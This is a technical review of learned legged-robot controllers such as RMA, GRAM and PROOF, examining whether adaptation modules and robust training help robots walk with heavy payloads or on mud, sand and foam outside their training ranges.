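Switching the module off puts the policy at a disadvantage because it trained with an informative z at every step and had no reason to learn a gait that works without one, as a plain randomized policy must. In simulation, RMA leads its own policy with the module off by 21 percentage points, but leads plain domain randomization by only 11. About half of the apparent benefit in simulation therefore came from the choice of baseline, and the benefit measured on the real robot may be similarly inflated.

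The later version of RMA for the two-legged robot Cassie shows how strongly a policy can depend on this input. In simulated runs of up to 20 seconds, Kumar and colleagues estimated the latent vector at the first step and then froze it, so the policy would keep acting on that estimate even if conditions changed and made it wrong. The robot fell after 7.1 seconds on average, compared with 14.0 seconds when the estimate kept updating.

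Plain domain randomization can also fail such tests. When Dai and colleagues tested a policy trained this way on a real biped carrying 15 kg, it failed every trial.

### The case for extrapolation

The real A1 walked at its normal body height while carrying 12 kg, twice the 6 kg maximum used in training. The main simulated test went up to 7 kg.

The robot used the same policy with the same weights whether the adaptation module was on or off, but above 8 kg it moved forward only with φ's estimates. Those estimates must therefore have carried useful information at loads φ was never trained on. This comparison cannot show that adaptation beats plain domain randomization. The simulated sweep to 15 kg does include plain domain randomization, and it also suggests that φ's estimates remain useful beyond the training loads.

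Kumar and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on Cassie, varying friction. They trained several policies with the same rewards and the same friction range, whose lower bound was 0.3, and then lowered the friction in a more detailed simulator. A learned policy without an adaptation module stayed upright down to 0.3, and RMA stayed upright down to 0.2. RMA went only slightly below the training range, but switching off a module cannot explain its advantage here, because the other policy had trained without the latent vector from the start.

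### The case against

"Twice the training limit" is a poor measure of how far a policy extends beyond its training range. In a separate experiment in his thesis, Kumar trained a policy with payloads of at most 0.5 kg and had the A1 walk with two half-litre bottles of water, which is also twice the limit. The bottles weigh 8% of the robot's mass, a load most controllers could carry easily.

Joint sag is a more physical measure of how far the 12 kg load goes beyond training. Under the assumptions used earlier, a 12 kg load makes each supporting knee sag about 12.3 degrees, only about one degree more than a 6 kg load does with the weakest and softest motors in training. This measure ignores momentum, but momentum was small because the robot walked slowly. Because the sag is so similar, φ may have returned a code for something like "heavy load, weak motors", and the matching gait would have helped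 because it pushes harder against the ground. This explanation gives no reason to expect similar success in conditions unlike any in training.

Other controllers have carried heavy loads on Unitree robots, several of them without an adaptation module. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies without domain randomization for the Laikago, a heavier quadruped. The real robot stayed balanced with an extra 10 kg while trotting and 8 kg while pacing, a gait in which the two legs on one side swing together. *CPG-RL* (2022) trained a policy to control coupled oscillators that generate the rhythm of the legs, with at most 5 kg added in simulation. The real A1 trotted with 13.75 kg, all the weight available in the laboratory. *ManyQuadrupeds* (2023) extended that approach to one policy for 16 robots and reached 15 kg on the A1.

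*Predictive Control with Indirect Adaptive Laws for Payload Transportation by Quadrupedal Robots* (Amanzadeh, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that handled a similar load without a learned policy. The controller plans the ground forces from equations of motion and corrects the mass in those equations as the robot walks.

| Controller | Loads in training | Heaviest load on hardware | Test |
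|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (RMA) | 0 to 6 kg | 12 kg, A1 | 3 m walk, slow |
| Xie and colleagues | None | 10 kg, Laikago | Balance for 10 seconds |
| *CPG-RL* | Up to 5 kg | 13.75 kg, A1 | Trot at 0.8 m/s |
| *ManyQuadrupeds* | 16 robots, from 2 to 200 kg | 15 kg, A1 | Trot |
| Amanzadeh and colleagues | No training | 13.6 kg, A1 | Flat ground at 0.5 m/s |

These results don't show that RMA's module had no effect. The controllers differ in gait, reward and joint stiffness, and so do the tests. Xie and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the robot stayed balanced for more than ten seconds, even if it didn't follow its commanded speed. By that standard, RMA's policy with the module off might have passed at 12 kg, since it rarely fell. The *CPG-RL* result is harder to discount because it came from the same model of robot with a lower training limit, a heavier load and a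 faster gait. A learned A1 policy can therefore carry at least twice its maximum training load without estimating the load in a separate module.

Estimating the load can still help a great deal. In simulations by Amanzadeh and colleagues, a robot carrying 6.5 kg succeeded on 88.2% of 1,500 uneven terrains when its controller used an adaptive load estimate and on 18.9% when it did not. Their method has no training range to exceed because it uses equations of motion that hold for any mass. A neural network trained with loads up to 6 kg has no such guarantee at 12 kg.

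### An experiment that could decide

The hardware result is good evidence that an RMA robot can walk with twice its training load, but weaker evidence that adaptation is the reason. Testing a plain randomized policy with the same reward on the same A1 at every load would largely show whether adaptation is responsible. *Dynamic Adaptive Legged Locomotion Policy* (2025) used a suitable protocol, raising the load on a real quadruped in 2.5 kg steps until the robot fell, with ten trials per method at each weight and a baseline trained with domain randomization. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 kg without reporting a load at which RMA failed, so its maximum load on hardware is unknown.

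Recording the latent vector would help answer the remaining question of whether φ does anything new at 12 kg. If its estimates at 8, 10 and 12 kg stay among those it produced in training, the robot is reusing a gait from training for a load it never trained with. If the estimates move steadily beyond that range and the robot keeps walking, both φ and π are extrapolating. The distinction makes little difference if the robot only has to carry 12 kg, but it matters for predicting what happens at 14 kg, or when the load also shifts or the floor is slippery.

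## Mud, snow and sand after training on rigid ground

A 12 kg payload exceeds the range of a randomized parameter, but most of the simulators used to train walking robots have no parameter for soft ground. Early simulators represented ground contact with springs and dampers. Ha and colleagues explain that feet then sink unrealistically far unless the springs are very stiff, and that stiff springs need tiny time steps, which slow the simulation. Newer simulators therefore treat the ground as rigid. Robots trained in them, including RMA's A1, have still walked on mud, snow and sand. The network is extrapolating only if soft ground produces movement unlike any that occurred in training.

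### A blind quadruped on moss, mud and vegetation

Lee and colleagues' 2020 controller for the quadruped ANYmal uses only joint and inertial sensors. They trained it in simulation on rigid hills, steps and stairs designed to make the robot slip and catch its feet. Steps were 5 to 30 cm high, stairs 2 to 20 cm, and hills had bumps of up to 5 cm. The friction coefficient averaged 0.7, or 0.3 on a set of slippery hills, and never fell below 0.1. The training program favoured terrain that the robot could cross 50% to 90% of the time, so the difficulty rose with its skill.

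Some of the robot's best-known field results fall inside this range. In an underground competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, two ANYmals completed four 60-minute missions without a failure. One of them walked down a steep staircase with 18 cm steps, a step height also used in simulation.

The forest tests involved changes that had not been modelled. Lee and colleagues compared the learned controller with a conventional one, which plans its movements from a model of the robot. Energy use below is the motors' mechanical power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, so lower is better.

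| Surface | Speed, learned | Speed, conventional | Energy cost, learned | Energy cost, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.452 m/s | 0.199 m/s | 0.423 | 0.625 |
| Mud | 0.338 m/s | 0.197 m/s | 0.692 | 0.931 |
| Vegetation | 0.248 m/s | No result | 1.23 | No result |

The learned controller never failed in the forest, while the conventional one often failed and needed an operator to reset it. The conventional controller's speed and cost of transport were measured only on the stretches it managed to walk, so the table understates the difference between the two.

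The comparison shows that the learned controller was better, but not that training on rigid ground was enough to prepare it for mud. The two controllers differ in almost every respect, and no third controller was trained on soft ground. The learned controller walked at about 0.4 m/s on a flat indoor floor, slightly faster on moss and about 15% slower in mud, where it used 64% more energy per metre than on moss. Any robot has to work harder in mud, so these figures can't show how much of the extra energy a policy trained on mud would save.

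Lee and colleagues conclude that simulating the variety of the physical world may not be necessary. They credit the controller's success to its two-second movement history, the teacher-student training and the adjustable terrain, and they tested each one's contribution by removing it. For example, when a simulated 50 N force pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, the policy with two seconds of history drifted 35.5% less than one with a single time step. But all of these tests used rigid simulated ground, so they do not show which of the three helps in mud.

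### Simulating ground that gives way

Choi, Ji and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* (2023) and put soft ground into the simulator. Simulating individual grains was not an option, because it can take days of computing to produce one second of motion. They used a simplified model in which the grains under a sinking foot jam together into a cone that moves with the foot. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, extended this model to two-legged robots. They give the vertical force on a patch of the foot in roughly this form:

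F = F_depth − c (dm/dt) v − m a

Here m is the mass of the jammed grains, c is a constant, and v and a are the foot's upward velocity and acceleration. F_depth is the resistance that builds up as the foot sinks. The second term is the drag from new grains joining the cone. It pushes upward while the foot moves down, and it grows with the square of the foot's speed because a faster foot gathers grains faster and brings each one to a higher speed. The last term is the inertia of the cone. Simulated rigid ground has none of these forces, since the simulator applies whatever force stops the foot at the surface.

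Choi and colleagues' model also includes a force that resists sideways motion and increases with how deep the foot is and how far it has slid. The model treats each foot as a single contact with evenly spread pressure, which is reasonable for a quadruped's small feet.

With the resulting controller, a quadruped called RaiBo ran at up to 3.03 m/s on a beach with its feet completely under the sand, according to Tech Briefs' *Enhanced Quadrupedal Robot Control Technology*. The same controller, without modification, also let it run on grass and a running track and turn at about 90 degrees per second on an air mattress. Choi and colleagues compared this controller with one that assumed rigid ground and concluded that suitable contact experience in training matters. In Popular Science's *This Korean robodog proves running on sand isn’t just for ‘Baywatch’*, Choi calls contact experience with deforming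 ground "essential" for such terrain.

That appears to contradict Lee and colleagues, but their ANYmal crossed mud at about a ninth of RaiBo's top speed on sand. In the cone model, the drag term is small when a foot sinks slowly, so a slowly walking robot mostly has to handle a surface that is lower than expected.

### What a rigid-trained policy loses on sand

*GM-Loco* (Kamohara, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of speed on a Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid. It compared one policy trained on rigid ground with two trained on simulated granular ground, where the force on each patch of the sole depends on the patch's depth, angle and direction of motion. One of the granular policies also had an encoder that estimates the ground's stiffness from recent movement. The paper tested all three in a more detailed simulation that treats the grains as a continuous material, at commanded speeds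 of 1.0 to 2.5 m/s. The table gives success rates over 100 runs, with the surfaces ordered from firmest to softest.

| Training ground | Stiffness estimate | Basalt | Sand | Poppy seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | No | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Granular | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granular | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The real robot's results were different. On the dry sand of a volleyball court, the rigid-trained policy followed commands about as well as the others up to 1.0 m/s, but it did much worse at 1.5 m/s and could not walk at 2.0 or 2.5 m/s. On basalt, it had almost always succeeded in simulation, but the real robot lost its balance at every speed from 0.5 m/s up. Kamohara and colleagues attribute this to the real basalt being uneven as well as loose. Both granular policies walked at every speed on both surfaces.

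The simulated sand was apparently more difficult for the rigid-trained policy than the real sand. No simulated run succeeded, even though about a third of the commands were between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, a range in which the real robot could still walk. How much performance drops therefore depends on the particular sand, but both tests show that a rigid-trained policy can lose the ability to walk altogether.

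However, the rigid-trained policy had no adaptation module. The experiment shows how much performance a policy loses from rigid training when it cannot estimate the ground, but not how much of that loss an adaptive policy like ANYmal's would recover. A humanoid is also easier to tip over than a trotting quadruped. Among the policies trained on granular ground, the stiffness estimate made no difference to success in simulation and improved speed tracking only slightly. It helped more when the ground changed. On a real patch of loose sand at 0.5 m/s, the policy without the estimate dragged its feet and lost its balance, while the policy with it walked through.

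Luo and colleagues come closer to testing an adaptive policy trained on rigid ground. Their comparison includes HT-2, which uses movement history and was trained on rigid terrain of varied shapes. On a real two-legged robot, HT-2 used 28% to 54% more energy per metre than their own controller, which was trained on simulated soft ground. The robot could walk with either controller, so the difference was in efficiency. Luo and colleagues don't name the surface for these measurements, though, so soft ground may not explain the difference.

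Their foam tests show more clearly how controllers fail. They tested controllers trained with other contact models, which in their simulations included rigid ground, on polyurethane foam with a density of 45 kg/m³. These controllers did not lift the robot's feet high enough, and it lost its balance or reached its joint limits. The controller trained with their soft-ground model completed ten walking cycles at 1.2 m/s on each of seven surfaces, from rigid floor to soft foam, and lifted the feet higher on the softer ones.

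The best gait can change with the ground. Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, trained a simulated 13.5 kg quadruped with identical rewards on rigid ground and on simulated moon dust. Compared with the rigid-ground policy, the moon-dust policy took shorter strides and kept its feet on the ground for longer, which reduced slipping. Early attempts to train on moon dust from scratch produced only tiny shuffling steps, so Vyas started from a policy that had already learned to walk on rigid ground.

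Training on simulated soft ground widens the training range, but policies can still fail outside it. Kamohara and colleagues also trained policies without a stiffness estimate on two simpler models of granular ground, including Luo and colleagues' cone model. Both policies succeeded in every run on ordinary poppy seeds, flat or uneven. On a loose bed 30 cm deep, they succeeded in 3% and 8% of runs, compared with 85% for the policy trained with the more detailed force model.

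### Familiar movement or general reflexes

The success of robots trained on rigid ground when they walk on soft ground has two possible explanations. One is that soft ground produces movement histories much like those in training, so the network is still interpolating. A foot sinking into mud would resemble one stepping into a dip, and a foot caught in roots would resemble one caught on a step.

The other explanation is that training produced reflexes general enough to work under new physics. The robot would lift a foot higher when it meets resistance and shift its weight when support disappears, whatever the cause. The network would then respond correctly to histories it had never received.

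The robot in Lee and colleagues' foot-trapping experiments had probably practised both of the collisions it reacted to, so its reactions may not be evidence of general reflexes. It lifted a foot over a step it had hit, although nobody had programmed this response, and it also reacted when an obstacle struck the middle of its shin. But the training terrain included steps of up to 30 cm, which are tall enough to hit a shin, and the teacher received a signal for shin contact.

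Lee and colleagues' decoder results also suggest that the robot's movement in dense vegetation was familiar from training. The decoder output an opposing force there that resembled the simulated pushes, and its uncertainty about terrain height was high. That uncertainty also rose when the robot hit a rigid step indoors and stayed high afterwards, so the network may have represented the forest as ordinary rough ground. The uncertainty cannot be used to test whether terrain is novel, because the decoder learned to produce it from simulated data alone.

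Soft ground differs from rigid ground in ways these substitutes cannot reproduce. Vyas notes that grains also push on a foot as it pulls out, whereas rigid ground exerts no force on a rising foot. Sinking also depends on how hard the foot presses, so a robot that pushes harder to recover may sink further, unlike in a rigid dip.

As with RMA's 12 kg load, recordings of the latent vector could help to separate the explanations. A researcher would run a rigid-trained policy on its training terrain, new rigid terrain and mud, and save the histories and latent vectors from each. The distance from each mud history to its nearest neighbour in the training data would measure how unfamiliar it is. The same distances for new rigid terrain would serve as a baseline, since histories never repeat exactly even on ordinary ground. The latent vectors need to be compared as well, because the encoder could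 convert an unfamiliar history into a familiar latent vector.

| Histories on mud | Latent vectors on mud | Meaning if the robot walks |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | Like those in training | Interpolation for both networks |
| Unlike those in training | Like those in training | The encoder extrapolates and the policy reuses a known gait |
| Unlike those in training | Unlike those in training | Both the encoder and the policy extrapolate |

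The detailed granular simulation of Kamohara and colleagues would allow this test without risking a robot.

In a related measurement, Luo and colleagues recorded 15 seconds of walking on each surface and plotted the latent vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The vectors clustered by surface stiffness and moved between clusters as the robot stepped from rubber onto foam and back. These sudden transitions had never occurred in training, and Luo and colleagues infer that the latent vector captures ground stiffness itself rather than memorized conditions. But their policy had trained on a wide range of simulated soft surfaces, so each surface may have resembled ones from training even though the transitions were new. The plot also includes no latent vectors from training for comparison, and t-SNE does not reliably preserve large distances. The plot therefore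 shows that the network can distinguish the surfaces, but not whether any of them lies outside the training conditions.

The evidence so far favours familiar movement as the explanation, at least for slow quadrupeds. The humanoid trained on rigid ground also fits, since it coped with sand at low speed and failed when faster steps disturbed its feet more. It is weaker support, though, because its policy had no movement history.

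### PROOF: falling back when the camera fails

A robot that could recognize unfamiliar input would not have to rely on it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, built such a detector for a Unitree Go2 quadruped with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. They use "out of distribution" to mean damaged camera images, such as those with a blocked lens, random noise or large false patches, and do not include new ground physics.

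The teacher policy receives an accurate map of the terrain, which training sometimes hides so that the teacher also learns to walk blind. The student estimates a latent code for the terrain from camera images. It also outputs a variance for each estimate, which training increases when the estimate tends to be wrong. A small network called the gate computes a score between 0 and 1 from the estimate, its variance and a code for the robot's recent movement. When the score falls below 0.5, the gate replaces the terrain code with zeros and the robot walks blind. The gate uses the estimate again only when the score reaches 0.8, which prevents rapid switching.

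The variance alone would not reliably indicate a damaged camera. It also rose when the robot jumped over a gap with an undamaged camera, because the landing edge was out of view. The gate learns from images labelled as clean or damaged, so it is closer to a classifier of known faults than to a general novelty detector.

Wang and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with stronger versions of the three kinds of damage used in training. These are the success rates over 100 runs per terrain:

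| Controller | Rough flat | Uphill | Downhill | Upstairs | Downstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never trained blind | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Blind training, no variance or gate | 96% | 79% | 84% | 73% | 91% |
| PROOF | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from learning to walk blind, and damage detection added 4 to 22 percentage points. The gate score detected 96.9% of damaged steps with the kinds of damage used in training and 76.0% with two new kinds, stripes and reflection-like ellipses. False alarms stayed below 0.5% in both cases.

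The real robot succeeded in 173 of 180 trials with damaged images, on flat ground and stairs. All seven failures were on stairs, and five involved motion blur, which was absent from the gate's training. Blurring blends old images with new ones, so the result may look like a plausible view of the wrong place. The gate may therefore be weakest when unfamiliar input resembles normal input. Soft ground may present a blind controller with the same problem.

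When PROOF's gate switches off the camera input, the robot relies on a policy trained on rigid simulated ground with friction between 0.2 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues did not test it on mud or sand. If the ground is also unfamiliar, PROOF has no second fallback, because the gate cannot switch off the movement history.

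## GRAM on the Go2 quadruped: adaptive and robust policies compared outside the range

GRAM, a controller for the Unitree Go2 quadruped, applies a safeguard like PROOF's to the movement history. Its adaptation module measures how uncertain its estimate of the context is, and when the uncertainty rises, the robot shifts towards a gait trained to withstand pushes. Queeney and colleagues compared GRAM with an adaptive policy, a robust policy and plain domain randomization on the same robot with the same training ranges. This makes their study the most direct test of whether estimating the context helps outside those ranges. Their 2024 version contained only simulations. The final version, published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in May 2026, adds trials on the real robot.

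### A spread of estimates

RMA's adaptation module φ returns one latent vector for each history and gives no sign of whether the vector is reliable. GRAM's module takes a second input, a list of random numbers ξ, so it can return many different vectors for the same history h:

φ(h, ξ) = φ_base(h) + φ_epi(h, ξ)

Here φ_base is an ordinary adaptation module and φ_epi is a much smaller network called an epinet. In the 2024 version, h covers 16 steps, or about a third of a second. At each step the controller runs φ with eight different draws of ξ. It averages the eight estimates to get μ, and sums their variances across the entries of the latent vector to get the spread, s.

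The epinet contains two small networks with the same layout, one frozen at its random starting weights and one trained. Its output is the difference between their outputs, multiplied by ξ. During training the correct latent vector does not depend on ξ, so the trained network must learn to match the frozen one. It learns this only on histories that occur in training. On other histories their outputs tend to differ, so the eight estimates spread out and s rises.

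### Blending towards a robust gait

The controller turns the spread into a weight α between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix the average estimate with a fixed latent vector, z_rob, reserved for unfamiliar conditions:

z = (1 − α) z_rob + α μ

α = exp(−β × max(s − δ, 0))

Queeney and colleagues set z_rob to all zeros, so the first term drops out and the blend simply shrinks the estimate towards zero.

They choose δ and β after training, by recording s under the training conditions. δ is the 90% quantile, the value that 90% of the recorded spreads stay below. They then choose β so that α falls to 0.01 at the 99% quantile. Suppose the two quantiles are 0.02 and 0.06. Then β = ln(100) / (0.06 − 0.02), or about 115, and the weights are:

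| Spread s | Position between the quantiles | Weight α on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or less | At or below the 90% quantile | 1 |
| 0.03 | A quarter of the way | 0.32 |
| 0.04 | Halfway | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | Three quarters of the way | 0.03 |
| 0.06 | At the 99% quantile | 0.01 |

Halfway between the quantiles, the latent vector has shrunk to a tenth of its length. By design, the rule also gives one familiar moment in ten a weight below 1, which is a false alarm. The exact quantiles do not seem to matter much, since performance in the 2024 version stayed about the same for other choices between 75% and 99%.

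The blend is applied only after training. The policy trains with full latent vectors and with zeros, so a partly shrunken vector calls for behaviour between the two it has practised, which may not be a good gait. The policy does get some practice with short vectors, because the encoder's output starts near zero and moves away only as adaptation earns more reward.

### Adversarial training instead of identification

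The zero vector triggers robust behaviour only because training links the two. Queeney and colleagues divide their simulated robots into two groups. In the adaptive group, the policy receives a latent vector computed from the true context, as in RMA's first stage. In the robust group, it receives zeros, and an adversary pushes the robot 5% of the time. The adversary learns the direction of each horizontal push. In the 2024 version, a push can change the robot's speed by up to 1 m/s by the end of training. One policy learns from both groups, which swap roles between updates, so a single simulated walk can include both kinds of training.

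The adversary's pushes knock the robot into postures and speeds that ordinary walking rarely produces. A policy that has learned to recover from those states may also recover when they have causes the adversary cannot create, such as added weight, a tilted floor or a locked joint.

Training with adversarially chosen pushes appears to help more than training with random ones. *Keep on Going* (2025) trained humanoid controllers with either random or adversarial disturbances of the same kinds and maximum size. In tests of walking with terrain sensing, the adversarially trained policy did better both with and without disturbances.

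Queeney and colleagues also tested two simpler ways to combine the two kinds of training. In one, each simulated robot kept the same role throughout. In the other, they trained separate adaptive and robust policies and switched between them when the uncertainty crossed a threshold. Both methods matched or slightly outperformed GRAM inside the training range but did worse outside it.

### Training ranges and tests

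In training, the simulator multiplied the floor's friction by 0.05 to 4.5 and the motors' strength by 0.8 to 1.2, and added between −1 and 3 kg to the robot's body. The ground was always flat. The tests outside the range come in two groups, near and far:

| Condition | In training | Outside the range | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added mass | −1 to 3 kg | 6 kg (near), 9 kg (far) | Past a bound |
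| Slope | Flat | 5° (near), 10° (far) | Unmodelled |
| Ground roughness | Flat | 5 cm (near), 10 cm (far) | Unmodelled |
| Joints | All working | Frozen joints | Unmodelled |

Even the payload tests are less clear-cut than the table suggests. The Go2 weighs about 15 kg. With 3 kg added and motors at 80% strength, its joints sag as much as they would with normal motors and a total weight of 22.5 kg, or a 7.5 kg payload. By this measure, 6 kg lies inside the training range and 9 kg outside it. But the robot would have had little practice with a heavy payload and weak motors together. If the simulator draws each motor's strength separately, only about one draw in 33,000 has all four knee motors below 85% strength and a payload above 2.5 kg.

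### The simulated scores

| Policy | Inside the range | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (teacher and student) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Plain domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust (adversarial) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The scores measure reward on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of successful runs. In the 2024 version, two thirds of the task reward is for following the commanded speed and one third is for turning correctly. With those weights, a robot that stood still for the whole test, upright and facing the right way, would score about 0.42. A far score of 0.42 is therefore very poor, and even 0.59 leaves much of the task undone.

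Outside the range, the adaptive policy performed about the same as plain domain randomization. It was ahead by 0.01 in the near tests and behind by 0.01 in the far ones. It also led by only 0.01 inside the range, which suggests that these training conditions left little need for adaptation. Queeney and colleagues likewise described the similar ranges in their 2024 version as moderate variations that require little adaptation.

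In that version, training also covered more varied conditions, in which any one of the twelve joints could be frozen. Adaptation then had a clearer advantage inside the training range. The adaptive policy also coped with moderately unfamiliar conditions but still failed in the most unfamiliar ones. So an adaptation module can work somewhat beyond its training range if that range is varied enough for it to learn something useful.

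The robust policy scored 0.07 less than the adaptive one inside the range and 0.17 more in the far tests. GRAM scored only 0.02 less than the adaptive policy inside the range and almost matched the robust policy in the far tests. It beat both of the policies it combines only in the near tests, by 0.04 to 0.05. There, the estimate may still carry useful information while the robust training protects against its errors. The advantage could also come from joint training alone rather than the uncertainty estimate. Running the trained GRAM policy with α fixed at 1, and again at 0, would separate these two explanations.

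### Widening the mass range

The adaptive policy became the best at 9 kg once Queeney and colleagues trained it on loads that heavy, so it had done worse before because its training hadn't included them. A designer who expects heavy loads is therefore better off widening the training range than making the policy more robust. This is not possible for conditions that nobody has thought of or that the simulator cannot reproduce.

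GRAM's uncertainty estimate tracks the training range as intended. In the 2024 version, the average weight α was close to 1 in familiar conditions and fell as test conditions moved further from those in training. After training with frozen joints, α was higher in the same out-of-range tests, because they were now closer to the training conditions. These are averages for each condition, so they do not show how often α drops in time to prevent a fall.

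### A contrary result at similar loads

In simulated payload tests by Yang and colleagues, which used the same range of training loads, the adaptive policy completed 84.6% of runs with 8.4 kg added, while the plain policy completed 1.0%. That load is three quarters of their robot's weight, so it is heavier relative to body weight than 9 kg on a Go2.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams measured. Averaged over every payload and terrain in the tests by Yang and colleagues, RMA completed 81.7% of runs and the plain policy 47.2%, but RMA's average reward per step was only 13% higher (0.0145 versus 0.0128). GRAM's scores are based on reward, which can make a large difference in falls look small.

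The plain policies may also have differed. During training, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the policy learns from its estimates. Yang and colleagues gave the critic privileged information about payload and friction. Queeney and colleagues found in 2024 that plain domain randomization coped better with very unfamiliar conditions when the critic lacked this information, so Yang and colleagues' baseline may have been unusually fragile. Yang and colleagues also tested one trained copy of each policy, while Queeney and colleagues averaged over five training runs. These differences don't easily explain a gap of more than 80 points, so the payload results still conflict.

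A test with a sudden load puts the adaptive policy in a less favourable light. Yang and colleagues doubled the torso's mass from 5.6 to 11.2 kg while the robot walked at 0.8 m/s. RMA lost more forward speed at first than the other controllers and varied most between runs, though its average speed error afterwards was lower than the plain policy's. Their own controller, CARO, recovered fastest. It compares the joint torques it commands with those that a physical model predicts for the measured motion, and passes the difference to the policy:

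residual = torque needed for the measured motion − commanded torque

The model assumes that the robot's body is fixed in place and ignores the ground, so the residual is never zero, but a payload changes it in a regular way. Calculating the residual does not depend on any training range, but the policy learned how to respond to it with at most 3 kg added. This may be why CARO's success rate also fell at the heaviest load.

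### On the real Go2

Queeney and colleagues ran their adaptive, robust and GRAM policies on a real Go2. The table gives successful trials:

| Tasks | Adaptive | Robust | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The adaptive policy failed too often on the hard tasks for chance to explain it, and it never failed on the moderate ones, which rules out a general problem with running it on hardware. The evidence that GRAM beats the robust policy is much weaker. The robust policy had all three failures in their 30 combined hard trials, but if the two were equally reliable, it would still have all three about 11% of the time.

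As in the RMA trials, the hardware comparison did not include a plain randomized policy, which makes no estimate of its conditions. It shows that adversarial training helped on the real robot, but not whether the adaptive policy did better than a plain randomized one. In simulation, those two policies scored nearly the same far outside the training range.

### Where the method should fail

GRAM's main limitation, as Queeney and colleagues acknowledge, is that its performance in unfamiliar conditions depends on how well the adversarial training captures the worst of them. They used a single adversary that pushes the body sideways, forwards or backwards. The robust gait could fail in conditions that are difficult in other ways, such as mud that grips the feet, even if the controller detects the problem. The researchers suggest adding several levels of robustness and trying other measures of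 uncertainty.

The detector could also miss a new condition that produces histories like those seen in training. If GRAM's module treated a payload as a downward force, as Lee and colleagues' ANYmal did, s would stay low, α would stay at 1, and the policy would act on a confident but wrong estimate. PROOF had the same weakness with motion blur.

Uncertainty can also guide a robot away from unfamiliar ground instead of changing its gait. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict where a robot's feet will land from a scan of the terrain and the commanded motion. The network's uncertainty distinguished familiar from unfamiliar conditions in simulation and in the real world. In simulation, a path planner that avoided uncertain areas made up to 37% fewer errors in judging which routes were feasible than planners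 that used only the terrain's shape. But this works only for hazards that a robot can see and walk around, so it doesn't help with a payload or a frozen joint.

### How much robustness

GRAM has one robust gait, trained against one strength of adversary. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, show why a single level may not be enough. They trained policies for the Go2 to maximize average reward while keeping reward from falling too low in a chosen share of the worst runs. A small share, such as the worst 5%, gives a more cautious policy than a larger one. They trained five such policies and one without the constraint, all on flat ground, then tested them in eight altered simulations.

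The most cautious policies did best with drifting velocity readings, delayed commands, rough ground and random pushes. In the first two conditions, the 5% policy earned nearly twice the ordinary policy's reward. The 25% policy did best on changed friction and with sensor readings that were often out of date. The ordinary policy did best on a 20° slope and when joint stiffness ranged from 10 to 50, compared with 22 to 27 in training, so more cautious policies are not always better outside the training range.

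The real robot gave a different ordering on a slope. Zeng and Dixit ran 15 trials of each policy in each setting:

| Setting | Worst 5% | Worst 25% | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden soft cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

An algorithm then chose among three of the policies on the robot by trying each in turn, recording its reward, and increasingly favouring the best. It converged within about two minutes on flat ground and on the ramp. On the turf it rejected the most cautious policy, which had stayed upright most often, because that policy walked slowly and earned less reward. The method needs no estimate of the context and no training range for one, but the robot has to survive trying the worse policies. GRAM's blend changes at every step, so it can respond to a sudden change, but it does not measure whether the robust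 gait is working better.

### Training with random forces

Random joint torques are a simpler substitute for varying physical parameters. In *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) trained the ANYmal C quadruped with a fixed body mass of 27 kg and a fixed friction coefficient of 0.5. Each joint received a random torque, which changed at every control step in half of the simulated robots and stayed constant for the whole episode in the other half. The designer chooses only two numbers, the maximum size of each kind of torque.

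Campanaro and colleagues tested the policy on random stairs in a different simulator, changing one condition at a time:

| Condition | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 27 kg | 22 to 65 kg |
| Friction coefficient | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Force on the body for 3 seconds | None | 0 to 150 N |
| Strength of gravity | 9.81 m/s² | 2 to 18 m/s² |
| Robot arm on the back | None | Fitted, in a second round of tests |

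A run succeeded if the robot advanced at least 2.5 m in eight seconds without falling. Policies trained with the mixed method and with the constant torques alone performed about equally well. Both often came close to a policy trained with extensive domain randomization and a learned model of the motors, and sometimes beat it. When the masses were changed, their success rate was on average 53% better than a policy trained only with the torques that changed at every step. With the arm fitted, that policy lost about half its performance even at the training mass, and the advantage of the other two grew to about 62%. Campanaro and colleagues also ran the mixed method on a real ANYmal C carrying an arm, and on a Unitree A1.

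These tests count as extrapolation if the training range is defined by masses and friction values, but the joint torques that the heavier bodies require may be much closer to those in training. The heaviest body adds 38 kg. If two legs carry it and each foot is 10 cm horizontally from its knee, each knee needs about 19 N m more torque. Campanaro and colleagues tried limits of 20, 30 and 40 N m for the constant torques, so the extra load is within what the joints experienced in training. The match is imperfect because a constant torque also acts while the foot is in the air, when a payload adds little torque.

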